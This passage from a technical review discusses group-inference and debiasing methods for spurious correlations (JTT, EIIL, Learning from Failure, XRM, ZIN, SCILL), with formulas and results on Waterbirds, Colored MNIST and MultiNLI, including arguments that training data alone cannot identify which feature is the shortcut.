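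Evidence from naturally occurring data is less clear. Qiu, Kuang and Goel found that inferred minority groups overlapped poorly with the true ones on all the real datasets they tested. They caution that labels in such data can be ambiguous even to people, and that how networks learn from them is not well understood. Still, the clearest early phases of shortcut learning occur in datasets like Waterbirds, which researchers assembled from separate parts.

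### How much a learned shortcut slows the core feature

Learning the shortcut also changes how fast the network then learns the core feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel calculate this effect for a network in which one part has fully learned the shortcut and the rest still outputs roughly zero. The shortcut is right in a share p of the examples, so the loss is lowest when the network gives probability p to the class the shortcut indicates. This means an output of log(p/(1 − p)) in favour of that class.

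Under the logistic loss, an example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class. That probability is 1 − p for a majority example and p for a minority example. The core feature is right in both cases, so both kinds of example push the network towards it, and the total push is

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p).$$

If shortcut and class were unrelated, p would be 1/2, the network would give each class a probability of 1/2, and the total push would be 1/2. Dividing the first total by the second gives the factor by which the learned shortcut scales down the core feature's gradient:

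$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{1/2}=4p(1-p).$$

For the shortcut itself, majority and minority examples push in opposite directions and cancel out, so it stops growing.

| Correlation strength | Factor 4p(1 − p) | Core feature learned more slowly by |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.84 | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 0.04 | 25 times |

In the experiments, too, correlation strength had little effect on the learning time up to about 80% and a large effect above that. The table describes only the moment when the network starts learning the core feature, and the slowdown weakens as the network learns more of it. LaBonte and Muthukumar's estimate of when the core feature overtakes the shortcut contains the same product of majority and minority shares.

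Where the network does learn the shortcut first, this slowdown helps group inference, because it prolongs the period in which the network's mistakes point to the minority. A partly learned shortcut has much less effect. Suppose the shortcut is the three-input staircase above, p is 0.9, and the network has found only x₁, which agrees with the shortcut 75% of the time and therefore with the class 70% of the time. The factor is then 0.84 instead of 0.36, so the core feature can advance at nearly its normal speed while the network is still learning the shortcut. The inputs to a parity shortcut don't help the network predict the class until it has combined all of them, and then the full slowdown applies. This may be one reason why the parities produced separate phases and the staircases did not.

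LaBonte and Muthukumar say their results support the finding that the phases may not be separate. This support is limited because it comes from a very short opening phase and from simulations in which the minority share stays constant, while their main theorem describes the opposite case. Qiu, Kuang and Goel found, as those simulations did, that separate parts of the network come to represent the two features.

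Qiu, Kuang and Goel found that even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature slowed the learning of that feature, though simple shortcuts slowed it most. They measured the delay by counting the training epochs until a network predicted the core feature with 97.5% accuracy on balanced data. With unlimited fresh data, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at a correlation strength of 99%. With a fixed training set, slower learning led to lower final accuracy.

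Defenders of the premise can point out that harder shortcuts reduced final accuracy less in one series of image pairs. The class was truck or car, and the shortcut was a handwritten 0 or 1, a handwritten 7 or 9, or a picture of a dress or coat. But the pairing of cats and dogs with trucks and cars shows that the loss can still be considerable when the early signal is too weak to use.

### Fast and slow versions of one shortcut

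Joshi and colleagues ran a better controlled test, comparing fast and slow shortcuts. Their dataset, SpuCoSun, has four classes of scene. They pasted a computer-generated object in the middle of each photograph to serve as the shortcut. The object is usually sports equipment in recreational scenes, fruit or vegetables in residential ones, baked goods in cultural ones and containers in infrastructure ones.

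In the fast version, each category has one kind of object, so all the sports equipment is golf balls and all the baked goods are bagels. In the slow version, each category has three kinds, such as golf balls, basketballs and tennis balls, so the shortcut takes longer to learn. Corresponding images in the two versions are otherwise identical. In both, 98.5% of the images in each class show an object from the usual category, and 0.5% show one from each of the other three. Networks learned the shortcut before the scene in both versions, so the experiment varies only how much earlier they learned it.

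The table gives worst-group accuracy for ordinary training (ERM), for three methods that guess the groups, and for training on balanced batches with the true groups. The last two columns subtract the result with the true groups.

| Method | Fast | Slow | Difference from true groups, fast | Difference from true groups, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% | −42.5 | −40.6 |
| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% | −0.9 | −14.1 |
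| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% | +1.9 | −7.7 |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| Balancing the true groups | 64.4% | 69.9% | | |

Each method's difference from the labelled method is a fairer measure than its accuracy, because it removes most of the change in how hard the task is once the groups are known and leaves mainly the accuracy lost by guessing the groups. For example, EIIL's accuracy was 1.5 points higher with the slow shortcut, but the labelled method, which uses the correct groups, gained 5.5 points.

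By this measure, the harm done by the shortcut hardly changed, with ordinary training falling short of balancing by 42.5 points in the fast version and 40.6 in the slow one. JTT's shortfall rose from 0.9 to 14.1 points, and SPARE went from slightly ahead to 7.7 points behind. The signal in the first model therefore weakened much more than the harm did. Joshi and colleagues examined the guessed groups and found that the methods assigned more minority examples to the majority in the slow version. They attribute this to the network relying partly on the core feature early in training when it cannot learn the shortcut quickly.

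The result does not depend on the choice of labelled method. Group DRO with the true groups reached 64.7% on the fast version and 65.5% on the slow one, and JTT's shortfall against it still grew from 1.2 to 9.7 points. The scene was not too hard to recognise in the slow version either. When Joshi and colleagues covered the middle of every photograph to hide the object, ordinary training reached 71.3% on its worst group, only slightly more than the 69.9% from balancing.

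### What the methods still achieve with a slow shortcut

Imperfect guesses are still far better than none. On the slow version, JTT beat ordinary training by 26.5 points, SPARE by 32.9 and EIIL by 36.6. These gains are 65%, 81% and 90% of the improvement that balancing the true groups would bring, which is a lot for someone who cannot afford to label the groups. They also indicate that the first model's behaviour became gradually less informative but was still useful when the shortcut was slower.

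The reply is strongest for EIIL. The second stage of EIIL is group DRO, so the closest labelled comparison is group DRO with the true groups. EIIL was 0.3 points below this on the fast version and 0.4 points above it on the slow one, both well within the variation between runs. On the slow version, EIIL was also only 1.7 points below progressive data expansion, a labelled method that starts training on a small balanced subset and reached 67.6%. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless name this method when they write that EIIL falls far behind labelled methods on that version.

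EIIL may have an advantage over JTT because it uses the first model's losses and does not need misclassified minority examples. This cannot be the whole explanation, because SPARE also uses graded outputs and its performance still fell. The ranking may also be specific to this network, because with a different pretrained model, SPARE did slightly better on the slow version than on the fast one, and EIIL did 3.6 points worse.

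Results on other datasets only partly support the critics. In the same study, JTT scored 5.0 points below balancing on Waterbirds and 7.1 below on CelebA. It scored 14.4 points below on UrbanCars, which has several shortcuts, and 12.5 below on SpuCoAnimals, a set of bird and dog photographs. These larger deficits could suggest that the standard benchmarks make JTT look better than it is, but ordinary training also did much worse on the newer datasets. JTT closed a larger share of the gap between ordinary training and balancing there (44% and 60%) than on Waterbirds (37%) or CelebA (28%). The datasets also differ in their numbers of classes and groups, so comparing them cannot separate out the effect of how quickly the shortcut is learned.

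In more recent work, methods that guess the groups still do worse than methods given the true ones. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports that JTT and two related methods generally improve on ordinary training, but only modestly, and that methods with true group labels gain more. Kumar, who describes the early-learning premise as well founded, reports a smaller gap for the method that blurs images after training. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, which is 82% of the gain from using the true groups (85.8%). The Waterbirds background is one of the easy shortcuts that critics have in mind, so this result does not show how the method would handle a shortcut that is learned more slowly.

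## The view that a first model can be made to follow the shortcut

JTT and SPARE take their first models from ordinary training, and such a model may learn part of the core feature along with the shortcut. Some researchers therefore change the training so that the first model relies on the shortcut as completely as possible. Nobody will use this model for predictions, so it can be inaccurate. According to Pezeshki and colleagues, the ideal first model would classify every majority example correctly and every minority example wrongly. Its worst-group accuracy would be zero, and the examples it misclassified would be exactly the minority groups.

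### Generalized cross-entropy in Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues built their method, Learning from Failure, around this idea. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss (CE), which is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Learning from Failure trains its biased model on the generalized cross-entropy (GCE) instead:

$$\text{GCE}(p)=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

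As q approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy. The gradients of the two losses differ by a simple factor:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=p^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial\theta}.$$

Examples the model already classifies confidently and correctly keep nearly all their influence on the parameters, while the others lose most of theirs. The table shows this for q = 0.7. Under ordinary cross-entropy, an example pushes the model's output for the correct class up with strength 1 − p.

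| | Easy example, p = 0.9 | Hard example, p = 0.1 | Very hard example, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push under CE | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Factor p^0.7 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Push under GCE | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The hard example still has about twice as much influence as the easy one, compared with nine times as much under the ordinary loss. If 95% of the training examples were like the easy one and 5% like the hard one, the hard examples' share of the total influence would fall from 32% to 9%. As the model comes to rely on the shortcut, it also gives minority examples a lower p, which reduces their influence further.

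Learning from Failure trains the final model at the same time and on the same batches, using the ordinary cross-entropy. It multiplies each example's loss by a relative-difficulty weight,

$$W(x)=\frac{\text{CE}_B(x)}{\text{CE}_B(x)+\text{CE}_D(x)},$$

where CE_B is the biased model's loss on the example and CE_D is the final model's. Suppose the biased model gives a landbird on water a 5% probability of being a landbird and the final model gives it 60%. The losses are then 3.00 and 0.51, and the weight is 0.85. For a landbird on land, with probabilities of 99% and 80%, the weight is only 0.04. A blurred picture that both models find equally hard gets a weight of 0.5, so a hard majority example can still count about twelve times as much as an easy one.

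On Colored MNIST with a correlation strength of 99%, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on the balanced test set from 50.3% to 74.0%. Group DRO, which was given the true colours, reached 71.3%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, Learning from Failure raised accuracy from 22.7% to 41.4%, compared with 32.1% for group DRO. It did less well on other benchmarks. In a comparison that Pezeshki and colleagues compiled, its worst-group accuracy was 78.0% on Waterbirds, where JTT reached 86.7%, and 50.3% on CivilComments, where ordinary training reached 69.5%.

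### Limiting what the first model can learn

Another approach is to make the first model too weak to learn the core feature. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) used a network with a single convolutional layer of four channels. The researchers took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and added a shortcut, such as a line of three red or blue pixels in the corner, to 30% of the images in each class. After training the small network, they trained a large network with each image weighted by 1 − p, the small network's probability of misclassifying it.

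Dagaev and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could use the weights to tell images with the shortcut from those without it. With weights from the small network, the classifier was right for 91.5% of the images. With weights from a large network, it was right for 70.0%, no better than assuming that no image had the shortcut. They assume that very simple solutions to hard problems are unlikely to hold in other settings, but concede that nobody can be certain which features are shortcuts.

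Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, applied the same idea to text, using a first model with 4 million parameters and a final model with 110 million. They examined 1,000 MultiNLI training examples that the small model misclassified with high confidence. In 43% of these, the second sentence contained a negation word and the model had predicted a contradiction. In another 43%, the two sentences shared many words and the model had predicted that the second followed from the first. Researchers already knew about both shortcuts, but nobody had set up the small model to use them.

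Sanh and colleagues then froze the small model and added its outputs to those of the large one during training. If the small model is confident and right about an example, the large model learns almost nothing from that example. On a test set designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, while accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. The small model must not be too capable, however, because if it learned the task itself, the large model would have little left to learn.

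A large network can also be restricted. Correct-n-Contrast, a method of 2022, uses strong weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights at every step and makes it costly to fit individual examples. Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, restricted the internal features. They had noticed that a strong shortcut makes a network's features more redundant, with a few directions accounting for most of the variation. They therefore added a term to the loss that rewards redundancy:

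$$\ell_{\text{reg}}=-\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^{2},$$

where C_ij is the correlation between features i and j. A network whose features all rise and fall together has little room for anything beyond the dominant pattern in the data. The table compares the resulting error sets with those from ordinary training. Precision and recall here cover all the minority groups, not only the worst one.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: precision, recall | With the redundancy term: precision, recall |
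|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 85.6%, 19.8% | 98.8%, 95.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 52.0%, 0.1% | 71.4%, 51.4% |
| Waterbirds | 37.8%, 11.7% | 54.8%, 55.0% |

The improvement on Waterbirds is smaller than it looks, because JTT's early stopping already achieved a precision of 49.0% and a recall of 48.8%.

Park and colleagues also found a case in which amplification made the final model replace one shortcut with another. They used digits on a two-coloured background, where the left colour matched the digit in 99% of the images and the right colour in 95%. The first, biased model in Learning from Failure followed the left colour and ignored the right one, and the final model then did the reverse. The final model classified 98.6% of the images correctly when only the left colour was misleading, but just 4.7% when only the right one was. With the redundancy term, the first model learned both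 colours, and the final model scored 79.1% and 97.0% on these images, but only 18.3% when both colours were misleading.

Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, left the network's capacity alone and gave hard examples another way to reduce their loss. They added an adjustable vector b_i to the network's output for each training example:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i)+\lambda b_i,\;y_i\big).$$

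If the network is slow to learn an example, the vector b_i can fit that example's label instead, which leaves the network little error to learn from. Removing these vectors after training shows which examples the network cannot classify on its own. Li and colleagues put those examples in the error set and continue training the same network with extra copies of them.

### Cross-risk minimization

Most of these methods need careful settings, which researchers usually choose using group-labelled validation data. Pezeshki and colleagues developed cross-risk minimization (XRM) to avoid this. It works as follows:

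1. Divide the training examples randomly into two halves and train one of two identical networks, the twins, on each half. Each example is then new to one of the twins.
2. At every step, update each twin on its own half, with equal weight for each class.
3. Have each twin classify the half on which it does not train. If it predicts some class with probability p, replace the example's label with that class with probability

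$$\left(p-\frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{K}{K-1},$$

where K is the number of classes. If the prediction matches the label, nothing changes.

4. Repeat the training with different settings, such as other learning rates, and keep the twins for which the largest share of labels differs from the originals at the end. Discard any settings under which the twins misclassify every example of some class.
5. Put an example in one environment if either twin misclassifies it and in the other if both are right. Each combination of class and environment is a guessed group.

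With two classes, the probability of replacing a label is 2p − 1, where p is the confidence of the prediction, so it is 20% at 60% confidence and 90% at 95% confidence. If the first twin's half contains a picture of a landbird on water and the second twin has learned to use the background, the second twin will confidently predict a waterbird, and the label will probably change to match. The first twin then trains on the picture as an example of a waterbird, so the picture now supports the background rule. As more labels change, they increasingly match the background instead of the bird.

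Dividing the data prevents memorization from hiding the minority examples, because a network cannot memorize an image it never trains on. Division alone would not be enough, because an ordinary network correctly classifies about 60% of the worst group in Waterbirds even on new images, so many minority examples would not be among its mistakes. Pezeshki and colleagues found that XRM needed both the division and the label changes.

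The twins can also classify validation examples, so XRM infers groups for those examples too, and tuning the final model requires no group annotations. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of group DRO with three kinds of groups.

| Dataset | Classes only | Human annotations | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
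| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |

On the first four datasets, XRM's groups worked about as well as the human ones, averaging 80.4% against 80.5%. But this depended on how the final model was trained. When Pezeshki and colleagues balanced the groups by discarding examples, XRM's groups gave 77.7% on Waterbirds, against 87.1% with human groups, and 44.6% on CivilComments, against 71.1%. XRM's lead over other methods without group labels is also smaller than Pezeshki and colleagues suggest. They name JTT as the runner-up, with an average of 58.9%, but their table shows 79.8% for Li and colleagues' method.

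The large gap on Colored MNIST comes from how the human annotations divide the images. This version has two classes, and the digit's shape agrees with the class in 75% of the images. The annotations split the images into two environments, in which colour agrees with the class 80% and 90% of the time. Colour is therefore a better guide than shape in both environments, so group DRO does not discourage a model from using it. In the test images colour agrees with the class only 10% of the time, so a model that uses colour scores about 10%.

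XRM instead separates the images by whether their colour is misleading. A model that used only colour would get every image in one environment wrong, so group DRO has to use shape, and its accuracy of 69.7% is close to the 75% that shape allows. The result shows that XRM found a more useful division than the one supplied, but not that it beats accurate group labels, because someone who had recorded each image's colour could have made the same division.

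### When the first model prefers the core feature

All these methods strengthen the first model's reliance on whichever feature it already uses most. Pezeshki and colleagues tested what happens when that is the core feature, using four versions of Colored MNIST. The core feature is shape in two versions and colour in the other two. In the test images, the other feature agrees with the class only 10% of the time. The table gives average test accuracy, with XRM again followed by group DRO.

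| Core feature | Shape agrees with class in training | Colour agrees with class in training | Ordinary training | XRM | Using only the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |

When colour is the core feature, ordinary training gives the best possible result, and XRM loses 35 and 28 points. The twins learn colour first in every version because it is easier. XRM then flags the images whose colour does not match their class, and group DRO uses those flags to make the final model rely less on colour, the feature it should use. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that XRM suits only problems where the feature learned fastest should be ignored.

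The flagged images in the last two versions are in effect mislabelled, because the core feature points to a different class from the label. XRM cannot distinguish such images from minority examples. Pezeshki and colleagues mention a related method, CrossSplit, which also trains two networks on separate halves of the data but treats confident mistakes on the other half as signs of wrong labels. Pezeshki and colleagues' own test on the unmodified CIFAR-10 is similarly ambiguous. The twins correctly classified typical planes in blue skies and deer on green land, and misclassified less typical pictures. The researchers conclude that XRM found a background shortcut, but some of the misclassified pictures may simply be difficult.

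Fazla and Hashemi's threshold for early shortcut learning gives a rough idea of how far reweighting can help. Reducing the influence of minority examples has much the same effect as raising the correlation strength, which shrinks the advantage the shortcut needs over the core feature but never removes the need for one. Reweighting can therefore help when the shortcut is modestly stronger than the core feature, but it cannot make the model learn a weaker shortcut first. XRM's label changes go further, since each correct guess makes an example's label contradict the core feature. But these changes begin only once the twins make confident mistakes, which may not come from the shortcut.

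### Amplification methods of 2025 and 2026

To keep the first model from memorizing the real training images, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, trained it only on artificial ones. They trained an image generator on each dataset and used it to produce 1,000 images per class. They argue that nearly all of these images will follow the shortcut if the correlation strength is about 95% or more. They then ran the first model on the real images and used its mistakes or losses to train the final model.

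The two versions of the method reached 90.8% and 91.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, about the same as group DRO with the true groups (91.4%). Ciranni and colleagues also report that using the first model's mistakes to tell majority from minority images was 89% accurate. Labeling every image as majority would be more accurate, because 95% of the images belong to the majority.

A generated image of a waterbird on water contains both the bird and the water. If all the generated images follow the shortcut, the two features predict the class equally well, and the first model will favour whichever is easier to learn. The method therefore prevents the model from memorizing real minority images, but it still needs the shortcut to be easier to learn than the core feature. Ciranni and colleagues also tried the method on CIFAR-10 without adding a shortcut, and accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.2%.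 Flagging hard images did not lower accuracy there, but the experiment does not cover datasets in which the core feature is easy to learn and many labels are wrong.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi amplify the bias by reweighting the examples after every epoch. The weight of example i is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\text{median loss}}\right).$$

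An example with a tenth of the median loss gets a weight of 0.90, and one with five times the median loss gets 0.007. The method then trains a second model to learn what the first missed. It uses the losses of both models to select a tenth of the training data, starting with examples on which the first model had a high loss, and trains an ordinary network on this selection.

Without group labels, the network reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 83.4% on a version of Colored MNIST with a correlation strength of 99.5%. Ordinary training with balanced classes reached 81.2% and 56.6%. But the theorem Fazla and Hashemi use to justify the method assumes that the shortcut is strong enough to pass their threshold. If the core feature is easier to learn, the examples that show it most clearly have the lowest losses, and the weights amplify that feature instead.

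*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not use a separate first model. During training, it averages the network's features over each class and measures how much closer each example is to its own class's average than to the other's. It puts the half of the examples with the lowest values in one environment and the rest in the other, then trains the network to rely on features that work in both. On Waterbirds, this division is necessarily coarse, because the 240 minority images would make up only 10% of the lower half even if they all fell in it.

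Wang and colleagues report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0% on their benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. They prove that low values indicate minority examples only if the core feature and the shortcut are distinguishable enough in the network's features. They retrain the last layer and choose the final model using group-labelled validation data, so someone must already have identified the shortcut.

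## The view that training data alone cannot say which feature is the shortcut

Amplification makes a first model rely more on one feature, but it does not show that this feature is the shortcut. Some researchers argue that no method can identify the shortcut from inputs and labels alone. When two features both predict the class in the training data, the core feature is the one that will still predict it after the data change, and the training data do not show which one that is. Inferring groups therefore requires an assumption or information from outside the training data.

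### One dataset with two possible origins

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, make this argument with the two-class version of Colored MNIST on which Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM. Shape points to the labelled class in 75% of the training images and colour in 85%, in these combinations:

| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
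| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Such data could arise in two ways. In both, someone mixed images from two equally large sources, called environments, without recording each image's source.

- Shape is the core feature and matches the label in 75% of the images from each source. Colour is a shortcut, which matches the label in 80% of the images from one source and 90% from the other.
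- Colour is the core feature and matches the label in 85% of the images from each source. Shape is a shortcut, which matches the label in 80% of the images from one source and 70% from the other.

Within each source, shape and colour match the label independently of each other. The share of images in which both match is therefore

$$0.75\times\frac{0.80+0.90}{2}=0.85\times\frac{0.80+0.70}{2}=0.6375,$$

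and the other three shares also come out the same. A procedure that receives only images and labels has the same input in both cases, so apart from random variation it returns the same model. Its first model also makes the same mistakes at the same moments.

Take an image whose shape points to class 0 and whose colour points to class 1, and suppose that the core feature gives the correct label. The label is then 0 if shape is the core feature and 1 if colour is. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proves that a model's accuracies on such images in the two cases always add up to 100%, so no model can score above 50% in both.

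Lin and colleagues trained models on both versions and tested them on images in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Suppose a model predicts the class that shape and colour both indicate when they agree, and follows shape in a share s of the images where they disagree. Its expected test accuracy is 0.10 + 0.65s if shape is the core feature and 0.85 − 0.75s if colour is. Each score can therefore be predicted from the other, and the last column of the table gives this prediction.

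| Method | Knows the sources | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core | Predicted from the shape score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% | 79.8% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% | 72.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% | 19.0% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% | 19.9% |

The three methods without source labels came within about two points of the prediction. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) did not match the prediction because it was also given the source of each image. IRM looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment, and the source labels show which feature has the same relation to the class in both environments.

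Lin and colleagues prove that any training distribution of this kind could also have been produced by another process with different core features, at least one of which is a shortcut in the original process.

### How EIIL divides the data

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, designed EIIL for data whose environments nobody has recorded. It has three steps:

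1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments in which the reference model's predictions are as unequally calibrated as possible.
3. Train a final model on these environments with IRM, group DRO or a similar method.

A model is equally calibrated in two environments if, among the examples that receive the same output h, the same share belongs to class 1 in both:

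$$P(y=1\mid \tilde\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1)=P(y=1\mid \tilde\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2)\quad\text{for every } h.$$

Here Φ̃ is the reference model and e₁ and e₂ are the environments. To find the split that most violates this condition, EIIL gives each example a probability q_i of belonging to an environment and adjusts these probabilities to increase

$$\left\lVert\nabla_w\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\right\rVert\quad\text{at } w=1.$$

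The factor w rescales the model's outputs. A large gradient means that rescaling them would lower the loss in that environment, so the model is overconfident or underconfident there.

Suppose the reference model uses only colour, and consider the images whose colour points to class 1. In the original sources with shape as the core feature, 80% of these images belong to class 1 in one source and 90% in the other, a gap of 0.1. If one environment instead holds all the images whose colour matches the label and the other holds the rest, the shares are 100% and 0%, and the gap is 1, the largest possible. Creager and colleagues prove that separating majority from minority examples violates the condition as much as possible when the reference model relies solely on the shortcut.

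Shape still matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, so the invariance method keeps it and drops colour. Group DRO did the same with XRM's similar split. In Creager and colleagues' experiments, the invariance method reached 68.4% test accuracy, slightly more than the 65.5% from IRM with the original sources.

EIIL shares XRM's weakness. If colour is the core feature and the reference model relies on it, EIIL makes the same split and the final model again ignores colour. This explains the 17.8% that Lin and colleagues measured. Creager and colleagues saw a similar failure when they reduced the label noise until the reference model learned shape.

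Many reference models use both features. Creager and colleagues state that EIIL may still find a useful split then, as it did on Waterbirds, but that nothing guarantees the split will violate the condition as much as possible. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. EIIL worked better there with reference models that were not fully trained. Creager and colleagues suspect that ERM mainly learns easy features, such as background colour, early in training, so they too rely on the assumption that shortcuts are learned first.

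### Why a correct reference model may not be enough

More than one split has the largest calibration gap. Putting every example of class 1 in one environment and every example of class 0 in the other also gives a gap of 1, but an environment with only one class is useless for training. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) proposes two criteria that a split must meet, assuming that the core feature and the shortcut are independent within each class.

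Their label balance criterion requires the same ratio of classes in every group. Bayes' rule shows why. For a core feature c and a group g,

$$\frac{P(y=1\mid c,g)}{P(y=0\mid c,g)}=\frac{P(c\mid y=1)}{P(c\mid y=0)}\times\frac{P(y=1\mid g)}{P(y=0\mid g)}.$$

If the ratio between the classes differs between groups, so does the relation between the core feature and the class, and invariance training penalizes the model for using the core feature. When Chen and colleagues applied EIIL's split to MNLI, the ratio between two of the labels was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. The same core feature would therefore give odds between those labels that differ by a factor of about 17 across the two groups.

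The other criterion, falsity exposure, requires that no predictive part of the shortcut keep the same relation to the class in every group. Otherwise the final model can use that part without penalty. EIIL's split can fail this test when there are two shortcuts. Suppose a digit's colour matches the class in 90% of the images and a small patch matches it in 80%, independently within each class. A reference model that weighs them correctly follows the colour whenever they disagree, so it is wrong only when the colour is misleading. Splitting the data by these errors exposes the colour, but the patch still matches the class in 80% of each group and looks as stable as a core feature. Park and colleagues saw a similar substitution when Learning from Failure removed one background colour and came to rely on another.

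Chen and colleagues tested this on digits with a colour and a patch, where the best possible accuracy from shape is about 75%. When they chose settings using data like the training data, EIIL followed by IRM reached 50.6%, the same as ordinary training. Replacing the groups EIIL inferred with the true majority and minority groups gave 50.7%, so the failure came from splitting the data into majority and minority groups, not from the reference model.

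The proposed method, SCILL, divides the examples into finer groups within which the reference model's output no longer predicts the class, then reweights the examples to balance the classes. It reached 62.5%, but only 51.0% without the reweighting. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut from MNLI fails, SCILL reached 69.1%, compared with 65.4% for EIIL.

SCILL makes better use of a reference model that follows the shortcuts, but it cannot verify that the model follows them. The proof that SCILL works requires the reference model to use only the shortcuts. For MNLI, Chen and colleagues trained the reference model on hand-crafted features of sentence structure, so people had already supplied the information about shortcuts that the labels lacked.

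### Time, place and other outside information

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, needs some auxiliary information z about each example, such as when or where someone recorded it. ZIN learns a function ρ that uses z to assign examples to K environments, while a model learns which features to use:

$$\min_{\Phi,\omega}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

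Φ selects the features, ω is a classifier shared by all environments, and ω_k is a separate classifier for environment k. R is the average loss and R_k the loss in environment k. The bracket measures how much a separate classifier would improve on the shared one. This penalty is large if the selected features relate to the class differently in different environments, and ρ is chosen to produce the environments that make it largest.

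Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN selects exactly the core features under two main conditions. H(y | x) denotes the uncertainty about the class that remains once x is known, x_c denotes the core features, and x_s denotes any one shortcut.

$$H(y\mid x_c,\rho(z))=H(y\mid x_c)\quad\text{for every }\rho$$

$$H(y\mid x_s)-H(y\mid x_s,\rho(z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for some }\rho$$

z must add no information about the class once the core features are known, and it must allow some split in which each shortcut's relation to the class varies. The proof also assumes that λ is suitable, that the classifier is flexible enough, that every feature adds some information, and that adding other features cannot cancel a shortcut's penalty.

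The source of each image meets both conditions in the digit example. If shape is the core feature, the uncertainty about the class given the shape is 0.811 bits whether or not one knows the source. Given the colour, knowing the source lowers the uncertainty from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. This difference is small but enough to tell the features apart with plenty of data.

Both conditions are also necessary for ZIN. If the first fails, some split makes a core feature look unstable, and the model does better by leaving it out. If the second fails, a shortcut looks stable under every split, so the model can add it without penalty and predict more accurately. EIIL violates the first condition because it can assign each example to an environment separately. For example, it could put the images whose shape matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Within each environment, the uncertainty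 about the label given the shape would then fall from 0.811 bits to zero, and shape would look like a shortcut.

Suitable information is related to the class only through the core features, or not at all, and it cannot be a direct cause or effect of the class. For photographs, Lin and colleagues suggest the time, the coordinates or the temperature. They tested several kinds of information:

- To predict house prices, they used the year of construction, after normalizing the prices within each year. The worst squared error on newer houses was 0.48, against 0.67 for ordinary training.
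- To recognise smiles in CelebA with gender as the shortcut, they used other annotations such as age and eyeglasses. The worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation and 67.3% with seven, against 47.6% for ordinary training and 75.0% for IRM with gender labels.
- To classify land cover in Africa from satellite data for other continents, they used location, which gave 66.1%, or climate, which gave 62.5%. Lin and colleagues blame the lower figure on the climate data, which help to predict land cover directly and so break the first condition. EIIL reached 64.8% without either.

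The theorem covers selecting from given features and, in an extension, linear transformations of them, but not the features that a deep network extracts from pixels. In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Yong and colleagues (2023) replace the outside information with input attributes that are independent of the class, and prove that these suffice under further conditions on the data. The digit example has no such attribute, because both shape and colour predict the class.

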